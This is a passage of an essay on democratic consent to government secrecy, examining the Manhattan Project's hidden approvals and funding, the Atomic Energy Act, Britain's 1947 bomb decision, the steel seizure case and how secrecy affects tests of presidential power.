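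Sagar therefore defends some leaks. He thinks an official can be justified in breaking secrecy rules to expose serious wrongdoing if she has strong evidence, limits the harm to national security and reveals who she is, so that the public can judge her motives. Many officials leak anonymously because those who identify themselves risk retaliation. Sagar accepts that a democracy will have to rely on some of these leaks too, although leakers can use anonymity to mislead the public for their own purposes.

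Leaks are a better check if officials don't control them. Pozen argued in *The Leaky Leviathan* (2013) that the government punishes few leakers partly because senior officials tolerate leaking. If so, leaks may mostly reveal what some powerful official wanted people to know. Sagar (2013) replied that presidents have been not only unwilling to stop leaks but also unable to, because they face legal, technological and political constraints that people underestimate. His explanation makes leaks a more independent check than Pozen's does.

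But leaks can't replace a public rule. Nobody elected the leaker to decide what the public should know, and she may release too much or act too late. Leaks are also least likely when a few like-minded officials keep a deep secret, which is when the public most needs them.

### Rules that are too vague

A rule that allows "whatever secrets national security requires" would be public, but citizens would learn almost nothing from it about what they had approved. The American classification rules have some of this weakness. In fiscal year 2008, agencies reported 23,421,098 classification activities, and Pozen notes that the published order governing them reveals little about what the documents contain. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that people's earlier commitments are no longer useful as a justification when it is unclear what they committed to.

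Defenders of second-order publicity can reply that citizens don't need to foresee every use of a rule. Pozen distinguishes secrets that fall squarely within what everyone assumed they were authorizing from secrets nobody could have anticipated. An undercover agent's identity is the first kind of secret, but the wartime radiation experiments are not. So one could test a secret by asking whether the people who debated the rule would recognize it as the kind of thing they had in mind. Some cases will be disputed, but many secrets will clearly pass or fail.

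New technology makes it harder to write public rules for secret projects, because a law that named a new kind of weapon before it was built would tell the enemy what to look for. But legislators could set limits that don't mention the technology. For example, Congress could require fresh approval from a designated committee whenever a secret project exceeds a certain cost or could kill many people. Citizens would then know in advance that the largest projects needed wider consent, even if they learned about a particular project only later.

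Officials can also defeat a clear rule by interpreting it in an unexpected way and hiding the interpretation, which produces secret law. *The Transparency Tax* (Woods 2018) concludes that people can demand maximal transparency about what the law requires. This seems reasonable, because officials can usually explain what a law permits without revealing whom they are watching. Legal scholars have also proposed automatic warnings. Heidi Kitrosser, for example, wanted presidents to publish a notice whenever they changed or waived a published executive order. The notice would tell people that the rule had changed without necessarily revealing how.

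A public rule must also bind the president. In *Secrecy and Separated Powers*, Kitrosser argues that when a careful public process produces a rule requiring disclosure, that rule should prevail over a president's claimed right to withhold information, known as executive privilege. Otherwise the president could use the rules that permit secrets while ignoring those that limit them.

### Two arguments for needing less publicity

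Mokrosinska's argument from content-independent authority may seem to make these rules unnecessary, because it relies on citizens having authorized a procedure. People already accept similar authority from courts. A judge can issue a search warrant and seal the evidence behind it, and the homeowner must still let the police in.

Mokrosinska does not base this on a right to privacy. The legal scholar Andrew Murray had argued that governments, like individuals, need time away from scrutiny, and that WikiLeaks harmed democracy by publishing leaked documents and so denying governments that time. Mokrosinska replies that private information is nobody else's business, so a government with a right to privacy could refuse to account for the information it withheld. Information that officials keep secret is still the public's business, and citizens can demand that somebody review it.

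However, her argument doesn't show that a particular decision fell within the limits she sets on the government's authority. The homeowner has to obey the warrant because public law allows judges to issue warrants on specified grounds. If a judge secretly ordered the police to take his house, he could reasonably deny that the judge had that power. Second-order publicity complements Mokrosinska's view because a public rule helps people tell which secret decisions the procedure covers.

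In *Secret Government*, Kogelmann (2021) challenges the assumption that more transparency is always better. According to a review from the Independent Institute, he applies to politicians an argument for secrecy that people already accept for voting and donations. A secret ballot makes it hard to buy votes, because the buyer can't check how anyone voted. A lobbyist who can't watch a committee may likewise find it harder to reward members who help him. Legislators may also speak more honestly and change their minds more readily without an audience.

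These benefits are plausible, although the evidence on lobbying could support either secrecy or transparency. Another Independent Institute essay about the book credits transparency with the opposite effect, since publicity may stop special interests from capturing the government while claiming to speak for voters. Publicity also lets members of less powerful groups check whether anyone is representing them.

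Even if Kogelmann is right, his argument mainly supports closed discussions. Many democratic constitutions began in private meetings, but people could read the finished text and decide whether to accept it. A committee that debates a new weapons program in private and then announces its decision has hidden only the deliberation. If it also hides the program, voters can't judge the decision, and secrecy is no longer just a way to improve a decision that the public will see.

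### What a public rule must specify

A particular secret can claim authority from a public rule only if the rule already specified:

- who may approve the secret, and whether they may delegate that power;
- what kinds of activity it covers, and how large a project may become before it needs wider approval;
- what harm from disclosure justifies the secrecy;
- who outside the approving office must learn of it, how early, and what they can do to stop it;
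- how officials must announce any new interpretation of the rule;
- when the secrecy ends, and what records officials must keep until then;
- what penalties officials face for breaking the rule.

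## Roosevelt, Congress and the atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs, had the approval of an elected president in a declared war, and Congress funded it. Almost none of the members who voted for the money knew what it was for. Some proposals for a national AI project borrow the program's name, so it is useful to know exactly who agreed to what, and when.

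### How the approvals accumulated

Franklin Roosevelt approved the bomb in stages. In October 1939 an unofficial adviser brought him Albert Einstein's warning that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible and that Germany was probably working on them. Roosevelt worried at first about finding the money, then agreed to have the subject studied. Gosling (2010), in *The Manhattan Project*, calls this the first of many decisions that led to the bomb.

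On 9 October 1941, two months before the attack on Pearl Harbor, Roosevelt met Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran the government's science office. Bush had British findings that a bomb was feasible. According to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*, Roosevelt told Bush to find out whether the United States could build one and what it would cost, but not to start production without further permission. Roosevelt also indicated that he could find the money.

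This approval was narrow, and Roosevelt had kept the next decision for himself. Bush sent him a scientific committee's conclusions in late November, but appointed people to run the research and to plan pilot plants before Roosevelt answered on 19 January 1942. Roosevelt's handwritten reply was "OK", with the advice that "you had best keep this in your own safe".

Roosevelt made the major commitment on 28 December 1942, when he approved full-scale plants to make uranium and plutonium for bombs. Bush had set out the plan that month in his *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (1942). He estimated the cost at about $400 million but warned that there were too many unknowns for even an approximate figure. Roosevelt approved $500 million, according to the Department of Energy's *Final Approval to Build the Bomb*. The government eventually spent over $2 billion.

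The few people who read Bush's report knew that they were approving something with consequences far beyond the war. He wrote that atomic energy might change the course of civilization and that it raised the gravest questions about postwar international relations. He mentioned a very slight chance that the plutonium process would destroy all life over a large area. He also asked whether the United States should pursue the plutonium route even if the war seemed likely to end first, because it also led to atomic power.

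Historians at the Department of Energy consider the December decision almost inevitable after the earlier ones. If so, there was no single obvious moment to ask Congress about the whole project, because each approval seemed to follow from the one before. Some of the later steps are also hard to find in written records. Anders (1988), in *Who Approved the Trinity Test*, looked for a document in which Roosevelt or his successor, Harry Truman, approved the first test explosion. He found nothing about the approval in the memoirs and histories, and thought a president might have made the decision gradually as the scientists produced new data.

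### Where the money came from

By December 1942 the project had received $85 million from construction funds that the Army's Chief of Engineers controlled. Bush wanted the president to ask Congress for at least $315 million more early in 1943. In the meantime, he wanted the Chief of Engineers to be free to sign contracts for more money than the Chief had.

Federal law ordinarily forbids officials to commit money that Congress hasn't appropriated. But in December 1941 Congress passed the First War Powers Act, which let the president exempt departments from the usual laws on contracts when he thought this would help the war. So the bomb project's contracts had at least a plausible basis in a public statute. The Act could not replace an appropriation, though, because the Constitution requires one before money is spent.

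Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war, described where the money came from in the War Department's *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945). Some came from appropriations to the Army's Corps of Engineers, and the rest came from a fund called "Expediting Production", which Patterson supervised.

In 1944 Congress put $800 million for the bomb under that second heading. Until then, officials had been drawing on money meant for other things, New York Times reporter Catie Edmondson, who investigated the episode, explained in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*. They now feared that Germany was moving faster and decided that this money was no longer enough. They asked congressional leaders to hide the new funding and discourage questions about it. Edmondson read the floor debates in both chambers and found that nobody asked about the item. In committee, members had discussed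 cadet training.

The phrase "Expediting Production" was vague enough to cover a plutonium plant, so the appropriation was probably valid. But it is weak evidence of Congress's consent, because someone chose the wording to keep members from asking what it meant.

### What members of Congress heard

In February 1944 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, took Bush and General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, to see Speaker Sam Rayburn and the leaders of both parties in the House. In June, Stimson and Bush briefed four senators, again from both parties. Edmondson puts the total at seven or eight members of Congress.

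These legislators were in a poor position to question what they heard. Rayburn had never heard of Bush, and Senator Elmer Thomas had never heard the word "fission". One senator learned of his meeting by telephone an hour beforehand and was told not to let even his staff know where he was going. Marshall's presence made a great impression in the House, and Stimson was very disappointed that Marshall couldn't come to the Senate meeting. Still, the legislators did hear about an atomic bomb, not just a secret factory. *The Legislative History of the Atomic Bomb Development* (Thomas, 1944) also refers to Stimson and the scientists outlining the work to a select group of senators and asking for funds.

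The leaders then helped to keep the secret. Rayburn once saw a congressman who had attended the briefing talking to a reporter and looking guilty. Rayburn took the reporter aside and said, "If you're a good American, you're not going to write about this," and the reporter did not. According to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project* (2018), leaders told other members that the hidden items were part of the war effort and should not be questioned.

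Some other members heard a vaguer account. Patterson wrote in a memorandum of 25 February 1945 that he and Marshall had mentioned the project "in a general way" to the House subcommittee on military appropriations, in closed sessions and off the record. Two weeks before the memorandum, he had asked another House subcommittee for permission to move more War Department money into "Expediting Production". He told them that the project was extremely secret, that the president had ordered it and that it was most important to winning the war. When they asked about cost, he said the government had spent $1.2 billion. He declined to answer several other questions, and the subcommittee raised no objection.

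Aides who worked on Senate appropriations later recalled that nobody had ever mentioned the bomb. This seems to contradict Patterson, but both accounts could be true. Patterson was describing House subcommittees, and he spoke to them of a "project". He told three congressmen that he did not know its nature himself. The aides could also have missed what their own senators knew, since at least one senator had orders not to tell his staff. Written records would not have helped them much. In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the government's account published days after the bombing of Hiroshima, Smyth acknowledges that papers from the project's early period often left out the bomb for security.

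Patterson's memorandum is better evidence for what happened in the House, because he was describing meetings from the previous weeks to a superior who could check. It doesn't show whether the Senate subcommittee as a whole heard even the vague version, or how many members guessed what the project was. About 120,000 people worked at the sites, and Patterson complained that constituents were passing on rumors. But a congressman who heard a rumor of waste at a mysterious factory in Tennessee would not have learned from it that he was voting for an atomic bomb.

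### The inquiries by Truman and Engel

In 1943 Truman, then a senator from Missouri, chaired a committee that investigated waste in war production. His staff began asking about a plant near Pasco, Washington. On 17 June Stimson told him by telephone that the plant was part of a very important secret development. According to HISTORY.com's *FDR's secretary of war stifles Truman's inquiry into suspicious defense plant* (2009), Truman stopped him before he could explain, saying that when Stimson told him something was highly secret, "that's all I want to hear".

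*Truman* (2005) reposts a partial transcript in which Stimson adds that he was one of only two or three men in the world who knew about the project. Far more people knew. The group that set policy on the bomb had five members, and DuPont, the chemical company building the plant, knew what it was making. Truman's committee later decided to visit Pasco anyway, but the War Department refused to allow the visit.

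Truman had the power to investigate but gave it up because he trusted Stimson. That was understandable in wartime, but he could not know how much he was agreeing to overlook. Roosevelt told him nothing about the project, even after Truman became vice president. Truman learned what the plant was for only when Roosevelt died in April 1945 and left him in charge of the project. That month, Groves (1945), the Army officer running it, estimated in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* that each bomb would be as powerful as 5,000 to 20,000 tons of TNT.

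Albert Engel, a Republican congressman from Michigan, was harder to put off. He sat on the military appropriations subcommittee and traveled to Army sites at his own expense looking for waste. Early in 1944 he insisted on visiting the project, but Patterson talked him out of it. In February 1945 he wrote to Stimson to complain. Patterson met with Engel and two other Republican congressmen and told Engel it had been indiscreet to dictate such a letter to a stenographer. Engel replied that his committee had a duty to find out what the public's money was for, and that he would demand an investigation unless he learned more.

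Patterson proposed to show Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, roads, housing and factories, which he thought would satisfy him "for the time being". He also suggested that congressional leaders choose two senators and two congressmen, all exceptionally discreet, to tour the main sites. In the Nuclear Museum's *General Leslie Groves's Interview*, recorded in 1965, Groves recalled advising Stimson on how to keep a congressman away from Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Engel eventually went there with a few colleagues. Groves claimed that the visitors were so impressed that they asked whether the site needed more money, but Edmondson warned Statecraft that some of Groves's statements should be treated with some skepticism.

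Engel probably did more to supervise the project than anyone else outside the leadership, because he could make trouble on the House floor. But Patterson offered him only a way to check whether the Army was overpaying for houses, and he still could not ask whether the country should build the bomb.

### DuPont's contract

The Army relied on private companies to build and run the plants. DuPont took on the plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington State, that Truman had asked about. The *1943 Memorandum Construction* (1943), a joint statement by the government, the University of Chicago and DuPont, describes how the company became involved.

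In August and September 1942 DuPont lent chemical engineers to the university for work that the Army described only as very important. In October it agreed to help design part of a plant without knowing what the plant was for. It learned the purpose in November, when the government asked whether large-scale production was feasible. DuPont's staff spent three days reviewing the research and reported serious difficulties but none that made the project impossible. The company said it had no experience in nuclear physics and suggested first comparing the plutonium method with the others. Three of its employees then sat on the five-member committee that made the comparison.

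The government kept insisting, and DuPont signed a preliminary contract on 21 December 1942, a week before Roosevelt approved the full-scale plants. The company therefore committed itself on the word of officials who expected the president to agree. His approval later gave the work a firmer basis.

DuPont charged the government only its costs and a fee of one dollar. A Senate committee had investigated the company in the 1930s over its profits from the First World War, and its managers did not want to be accused of war profiteering again. The government also promised to protect DuPont from liability for anything that went wrong. DuPont argued that a company doing the work only for the war effort should not have to risk its resources when nobody could measure the dangers.

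If a reactor's cooling water stopped for a few seconds and the safety devices failed, the reactor could burst and release a cloud of radioactive smoke that would kill or injure people until the wind diluted it. Pasco was 33 miles from the nearest reactor. The plant would also produce up to 25 million gallons of radioactive waste a year, which the operators would have to store indefinitely.

DuPont reasonably demanded the indemnity and might have refused the work without it. But the indemnity moved a possibly enormous bill to taxpayers whose representatives had not heard of the risk. It also did nothing for people living near Hanford, who could have made a claim against the government after an accident but would have had no warning beforehand. Most of the workers knew little more, and the three parties agreed that engineers and supervisors "are told what must be done but not why".

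DuPont's managers knew the purpose of the plant, studied the hazards and could say no, which gave them a much better chance to refuse than the House of Representatives ever had. The small fee also makes it less likely that they agreed for profit. But neither fact gave the company any authority from the public. It could claim at most to be acting for a government that had such authority. It had also tried to limit its own part by agreeing only to deliver the plutonium, for which the government then took full responsibility.

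### The secret agreements with Britain

British scientists had shared their research with the Americans, and by late 1942 American officials were considering how much to share in return. Bush set out three options: stop the exchange, continue it in full, or share only what the other country could use during the war. He preferred the third but admitted that Britain might not accept it. The British lacked the resources for a full bomb project of their own while fighting for survival, and according to Gosling, they reluctantly accepted American leadership.

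Roosevelt and Winston Churchill settled the dispute at Quebec on 19 August 1943. They agreed never to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else or share information about it without each other's consent. Churchill also let the American president decide what commercial benefit Britain could have from atomic energy after the war. In June 1944 the two leaders set up the Combined Development Trust to buy up uranium. The Army's official history (Office of the Chief of Military History, 1985) lists the trust as an agency for controlling ore. That September, at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, they agreed to continue full collaboration after Japan's defeat unless both governments decided to end it.

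Presidents often make wartime military agreements with allies without submitting them to the Senate, so it was not obviously unlawful for Roosevelt to do so. But his agreements extended into peacetime, and the one made at Quebec gave the British government a veto over the use of an American weapon. Jay defended secrecy in preliminary negotiations on the assumption that the Senate would vote on the treaty itself, and nobody planned a Senate vote on these agreements. British representatives formally consented to the use of the bomb against Japan in July 1945, but nobody asked Congress to consent.

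The Hyde Park agreement was a poor way to bind the country because it was kept so secret that the American government lost track of it. Roosevelt's copy was misfiled, and after his death officials had to ask the British for another.

### How far the votes in Congress count

The Manhattan Project has a better claim to democratic legitimacy than most secret programs. Congress had declared war and given the president wide powers to fight it. It had voted huge sums for weapons without expecting to hear about each one, and the bomb took less than one percent of the war's cost. Leaders of both parties knew about the project and helped fund it, and any of them could have refused. Officials had good reason to think that Germany was also trying to build a bomb and that publicity would help the German effort. The secret also came out quickly, since nobody could hide the destruction of Hiroshima.

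A defender could add that members of Congress chose their leaders partly to handle matters like this. A rank-and-file member who votes for a military budget in wartime knows that the leadership has heard things he hasn't, and may be content with that.

This is a reasonable defense of developing a weapon in secret, but it is less convincing for a project whose planners expected it to transform international relations. The backbencher may have agreed not to ask about a new radar set or a landing site in France, but he had no reason to think his vote would commit the country to new kinds of energy and war. Since the leaders had agreed to discourage questions, he could not count on them to raise the issue for him.

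The executive also chose when the congressional leaders would find out. Stimson briefed Rayburn when the administration needed more money, fourteen months after Roosevelt approved the full-scale plants. By then construction at Hanford and Oak Ridge was well under way, and refusing the money would have meant abandoning the plants. An earlier briefing would have given the leaders a better chance to say no.

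Nobody outside the project could ask whether the reasons for it still held. Roosevelt had agreed to the research because he would not risk Hitler being the only one with such bombs. Gosling writes that an Allied intelligence mission dispelled the fear of a German bomb in 1944. The war with Japan was not over, so there were still arguments for continuing, but they were different from the original one, and the officials who accepted them were already building the bomb.

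No statute or other public rule specified who could approve a secret weapons project of this size, or which legislators had to be told and how soon. A rule requiring a committee's approval above a set cost, say $100 million, would have brought the bomb before legislators by early 1943. Without such a rule, Stimson and his colleagues briefed legislators as they thought wise. Their choice set a precedent, and Edmondson recounts the journalist Tim Weiner's theory that the hidden money of 1944 began the "black budget", the secret spending on intelligence and weapons that grew during the Cold War.

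### What the Atomic Energy Act ratified

After the war, Congress could decide openly about atomic energy for the first time. On 3 October 1945 Truman urged it to pass a bill from Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the sponsors wanted a quick vote, but the bill met resistance in the Senate because parts of it seemed to let military control continue by indirect means. The Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945), under Senator Brien McMahon, began hearings that November and questioned Groves in person. After months of argument among politicians, soldiers and scientists, Congress passed McMahon's bill instead, and Truman signed it on 1 August 1946.

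The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put the plants and weapons under a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The commission could make bombs only with the president's express consent, which it had to obtain at least once a year. The act also created a joint committee of Congress and required the commission to keep it fully informed. These public rules dealt with secrecy much better than the wartime arrangements had, because citizens could know who could approve bomb production and which legislators would hear about it, even though the number of bombs remained secret.

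Congress had a real choice when it passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, and it rejected the plan that the administration had first supported. So the act gave the American nuclear program a democratic basis from then on. It is much harder to read the act as ratifying what came before, because it contained nothing like Congress's explicit approval of Lincoln's military orders in 1861. A senator could vote for civilian control of the bomb while believing that Roosevelt should have asked Congress before building it, or that Truman should not have used it.

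Ratification requires knowledge of the material facts, and Congress also lacked some of these. *A New Chilling Secret About the Manhattan Project* (Kaplan, 2023), published in *Slate*, reports on declassified papers showing that Groves misled Congress and the public about the effects of radiation. Kaplan thinks Groves was at first ignorant, then in denial, and finally deliberately deceptive. Members of Congress deciding what to do about atomic weapons had been relying on a witness who understated what the weapons did to people.

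Most members did not know about the Quebec agreement either. The act sharply restricted the sharing of atomic information with other countries, including Britain, to which Roosevelt had promised collaboration in writing. Leading senators learned of the British veto only in 1947 and were angry, and the two governments dropped it in January 1948. Churchill later said that when he showed McMahon the agreement, McMahon told him there would have been no such act if the senators had seen it. Congress had broken an American commitment without knowing it existed, so the act can't be taken as approval or rejection of that commitment.

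### The British decision of 1947

Britain built its own bomb partly because it had lost American help. Clement Attlee, the Labour prime minister, made the decision on 8 January 1947 in a committee of six ministers and did not put it to the full cabinet. Two senior ministers who had objected to the cost of an earlier atomic proposal were not on the committee.

Attlee had recently won a large majority in the House of Commons, and British governments did not need a statute to develop a weapon. But he had a weaker excuse for secrecy than Roosevelt. Britain was at peace, and Parliament was sitting. It was also public knowledge by then that atomic bombs were possible, so announcing a British bomb would have revealed much less than an American announcement in 1942. The people most likely to object were members of his own party and cabinet.

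The British Parliament found out that the country was developing atomic weapons on 12 May 1948, when a Labour member asked whether the government was making adequate progress with modern weapons. The defence minister, A. V. Alexander, replied that it was developing all types, including atomic ones. When asked for details, he said that giving them would not be in the public interest. The government had arranged the question so that it could release the news quietly, and hardly anyone pursued it.

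Those few words still made the existence of the British project public, though its details remained secret. Congress had no such public acknowledgment of the American project until Hiroshima. More than four years remained before the first British test in October 1952, so members of Parliament could have demanded a debate or tried to cut the money, though they would have had trouble finding it. When Churchill returned to office in 1951, he was surprised to discover that Attlee's government had spent about £100 million on the project without clearly telling Parliament.

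## The steel seizure case and the limits of presidential power

During World War II, nobody asked a court whether Roosevelt had the legal power to commit the country to an atomic bomb, since hardly anyone who might have objected knew about it. In 1952, Harry Truman publicly announced a wartime order to seize steel mills without authorization from Congress, and the Supreme Court ruled on it within eight weeks. The case also gave American lawyers the test they still use to decide whether a president may act alone.

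### Truman takes over the mills

In late 1951, during the Korean War, the steelworkers' union and the steel companies failed to agree on a new contract. Federal mediators could not settle the dispute, and on 4 April 1952 the union called a nationwide strike for just after midnight on 9 April. Nearly all weapons needed steel, so President Truman thought a stoppage would endanger the country's defense. A few hours before the strike, he ordered Charles Sawyer, the secretary of commerce, to seize most of the country's steel mills. Sawyer told the company presidents to keep running the mills as managers for the United States.

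According to the justices' opinions, reproduced on FindLaw, Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next morning and wrote again twelve days later, but Congress did nothing. The companies obeyed under protest and sued Sawyer. On 30 April a district judge ordered the government to stop holding the mills, and an appeals court suspended his order the same day. The Supreme Court took the case on 3 May, heard argument on 12 May and ruled against Truman on 2 June.

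The case could move this quickly only because the seizure was public. The owners knew which official had taken their property, and they had a copy of the order, which gave its reasons and the legal powers it relied on. They could describe exactly what they had lost, and the government's lawyers could not deny that the seizure had happened.

In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Supreme Court majority that the president's power had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and he found authority for the seizure in neither. Two statutes allowed the government to seize property under certain conditions, but the government admitted that it had not met them, and complained that one procedure was "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". In 1947 Congress had rejected a proposal to let presidents seize plants to stop strikes,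 in the House by more than three to one. Black also refused to treat a labor dispute at home as part of commanding an army in the field. Three justices dissented because they thought the military and economic emergency justified the seizure.

The six justices in the majority disagreed about how much a president can do in an emergency. According to Fisher's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube CO. v. Sawyer 343 U.S. 579 (1952)*, only Black and William O. Douglas insisted that a president needs specific authority to seize private property. Felix Frankfurter left open whether a president could order a short seizure that would end automatically unless Congress approved it. Douglas thought that Congress could ratify a seizure afterwards, but that the seizure would be unlawful until it did. He reasoned that the government must pay for property it takes and that only Congress can raise the money.

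### Jackson's three categories

Judges and government lawyers now rely mostly on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. As Roosevelt's attorney general, Jackson had defended the president's 1941 seizure of an aircraft plant, which the government cited in the steel case. Jackson replied that a judge can't treat an advocate's "self-serving press statements" as legal authority, even if the judge was that advocate.

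Jackson thought a president's powers grow and shrink depending on what Congress has done. He described three situations:

- **Congress has authorized the act**, expressly or by implication. The president then has all his own power plus everything Congress can delegate, and anyone who challenges him will probably lose. Jackson put *Curtiss-Wright* here.
- **Congress has been silent.** The president must rely on his own powers, but in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight" he and Congress may share authority, or nobody may be sure who has it. Congress's inertia can then enable the president to act, or even invite him to.
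- **Congress is opposed**, expressly or by implication. The president has only his own constitutional powers, minus any that Congress has over the subject. A court can uphold the act only by deciding that Congress has no right to control the matter.

To classify an act, a court first looks for a statute that authorizes it. If there is none, the court asks whether Congress has dealt with the subject in a way that rules the act out. In the steel case, the government conceded that no statute authorized the seizure. No law expressly barred it either, but Jackson found that Congress had made its wishes clear by providing three other ways to deal with such problems, none of which Truman had used. Jackson also rejected the claim that the matter belonged to the president alone, because the Constitution makes Congress responsible for raising and supplying the armed forces.

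As with Kant's test, the outcome often depends on how one describes the act. Congress had authorized Truman to supply the army in Korea but had refused to let him seize factories during a strike. Jackson chose the more specific description, which seems right because that was the question Congress had considered.

Jackson also saw the danger of secrecy. He found it alarming that a president whose conduct of foreign affairs "often even is unknown" might send troops abroad and then claim wartime powers over industry at home. He wanted Congress to grant emergency powers in advance by statute, and the attorney general had listed ninety-nine such statutes in 1939. People could then read what a president may do in an emergency. This is close to second-order publicity, although Jackson was mainly worried about who controlled the powers.

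### When silence counts as consent

The Supreme Court gave more weight to Congress's silence in *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981). Iran had released its American hostages that January under an agreement that required the United States to end lawsuits against Iran in American courts and send the claims to an international tribunal. Dames & Moore, an engineering company, said Iran owed it more than three million dollars for work on a nuclear power project. It argued that the president had no power to suspend its lawsuit.

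Justice William Rehnquist, who had been Jackson's law clerk in 1952, wrote the Court's opinion. He found no statute that authorized the suspension. But presidents had long settled claims against foreign governments, and Congress had passed a law in 1949 to help distribute the money from such settlements. Congress had also held hearings on the agreement with Iran without trying to block it. Rehnquist concluded that Congress had accepted the practice. He treated Jackson's categories as points along a spectrum, so an act could fall between authorization and silence.

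He borrowed part of this reasoning from Frankfurter's opinion in the steel case. Frankfurter had written that an executive practice can help show what the president's powers are if it has been "long pursued to the knowledge of the Congress and never before questioned". Congress's knowledge is essential to this reasoning. Congress knew about the claims settlements and could have objected at any time, so its failure to do so was some evidence that it agreed.

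The Court has recently become less willing to infer consent from Congress's silence. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided in February 2026, six justices held that a 1977 emergency statute did not let President Donald Trump impose tariffs. The government conceded that a president has no peacetime power of his own to impose tariffs, so it needed a statute and could not rely on silence. The statute it cited let the president "regulate" imports but did not mention tariffs. The government also cited *Dames & Moore*, but Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the Court, called that decision "exceedingly narrow". The justices cited the steel case fifteen times in their opinions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court throws out Trump tariffs and upholds Constitution*.

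The government also argued that Congress had known about a 1975 court decision that read similar words in an earlier statute to allow tariffs. The Supreme Court answered that this knowledge fell well short of showing that Congress had adopted that reading. The Court was interpreting a statute, not evaluating a presidential practice, but its reasoning suggests that Congress can hardly be responsible for an interpretation it has never heard of, since even knowing about one isn't enough.

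Roberts and two other justices went further and required a president to show clear authorization for such an extraordinary power. They thought it significant that no president had used the statute for tariffs in about fifty years. Three more justices agreed with the result but thought ordinary statutory interpretation was enough to reach it. Requiring clear authorization would seriously hinder most secret projects, because Congress can't clearly authorize something officials are hiding from it.

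### When Congress cannot say no

A president can also win against the expressed will of Congress. Jackson's example of Congress limiting a president was *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that upheld a law restricting when a president could fire members of the Federal Trade Commission. In June 2026, the Supreme Court overruled that decision by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* and held that the president may fire a commissioner without cause. On the same day, the Court upheld a narrow restriction on firing governors of the Federal Reserve. According to the law firm Jones Day (2026), it relied on a historical tradition of independent control over monetary policy.

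*Slaughter* also includes the principle that no branch can use "adverse possession" to claim power that the Constitution gives to another. Adverse possession is a rule of property law under which someone who occupies another person's land for long enough can become its owner. The principle is somewhat hard to reconcile with the Court's respect for tradition in the Federal Reserve case. But that conflict does not help a president who has acted secretly for years, because even in property law the occupation must be open, so that the owner has a chance to object.

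Justice Clarence Thomas would protect presidents further. In a 2026 immigration case, he argued that courts may not examine what a president does within his "conclusive and preclusive" authority, even if the president violates the Constitution. No other justice joined this opinion (Root 2026, *Clarence Thomas Doubled Down on Presidential Power*), though Thomas was quoting the Court's 2024 decision on presidential immunity from prosecution. The quoted phrase comes from Jackson, who used it to warn judges to be cautious about such claims, because accepting one leaves Congress with no say.

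### What secrecy does to the test

If Congress doesn't know about a presidential action, its silence is no evidence of what it wants. The action may still be lawful, but the president must rely entirely on his own constitutional powers. A government lawyer who cites years without objection from Congress should have to show that Congress could have objected.

The implications are less clear if a few members of Congress know about a secret project. If a president tells the Speaker of the House about the project and forbids her to discuss it, her silence is at most evidence of her own opinion. Treating her silence as that of Congress would let the president choose which member speaks for the other 534.

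In 1944, the Supreme Court considered whether Congress had approved a program by funding it. Mitsuye Endo, an American citizen of Japanese descent, was being held in a government camp although officials conceded that she was loyal. The government argued that Congress had ratified her detention by funding the agency that ran the camps. The Court said that Congress can ratify an action through an appropriation, but the appropriation must "plainly show a purpose to bestow the precise authority which is claimed". A lump sum for the whole agency did not show that purpose, even though the agency had described its procedures to Congress.

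That year's disguised appropriation for the atomic bomb would probably fail this standard. But the bomb project raised different legal questions, since building a weapon doesn't imprison anyone.

An act that Congress has forbidden stays in the same legal category whether or not it is secret. The objection that the surveillance program Stellarwind conflicted with FISA was just as strong while the program was hidden, but secrecy kept most of the people who might have raised it from learning about the program.

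### A secret order to cool the planet

Suppose a president orders Air Force planes to spread reflective particles in the stratosphere. The particles would reflect some sunlight and cool the Earth, as large volcanic eruptions have done. They would fall out within a few years, so the planes would have to keep replacing them. The particles might also change rainfall in countries whose governments had never heard of the plan. The president classifies the order, pays for it from a general Air Force budget and tells nobody in Congress.

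If Congress has never said anything about cooling the planet, the order seems to belong in Jackson's zone of twilight. But a court can't infer anything from Congress's silence, because Congress didn't know there was anything to discuss. The president would have to rely on his own powers, probably as commander in chief. Jackson was willing to interpret that power generously when a president used the armed forces against the outside world to protect the country. But the president isn't using these planes to fight anyone, and the particles will affect farms in Kansas as much as farms abroad. The president would have a weak case, though a judge who gave great weight to national security claims might accept it.

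A court would also check whether Congress had been silent. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies, including the Air Force, to study the environmental effects of their major actions. A law can conflict with a secret project even if nobody in Congress was thinking of the project when they passed it.

If Congress voted $50 million for research on reflective particles, the president's lawyers could say that Congress supports the idea. But under the standard in Endo's case, money for research doesn't plainly authorize a permanent fleet. A flight that releases a few kilograms to see how the particles spread might count as research, but ten years of flights intended to change the temperature would not.

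The research money doesn't by itself show that Congress opposed using the particles, either. Members may have wanted to see the results before deciding. The case would be much more like the steel seizure if Congress had debated and rejected an amendment to allow full-scale flights, or had barred spending the money on any outdoor release. The president would then need to show that the Constitution gives him exclusive control over the Earth's temperature, and it is hard to imagine a court agreeing.

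The last possibility is that Congress has required public reporting. The Weather Modification Reporting Act of 1971 requires anyone who tries to change the weather in the United States to report it to the secretary of commerce, who keeps a record and publishes summaries. The Act's definition of weather modification covers attempts to change the composition or behavior of the atmosphere and is broad enough to include releasing reflective particles.

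But the Act, as Congress passed it, exempts anyone acting solely as an employee, agent or contractor of the federal government. The Air Force crews therefore don't have to report, and neither does a private company the government hires to fly the planes. The company would lose the exemption if it also sprayed particles for private customers, because it would no longer be acting solely for the government. The law also applies only to activities in the United States, so it may not cover planes that release particles over the open ocean.

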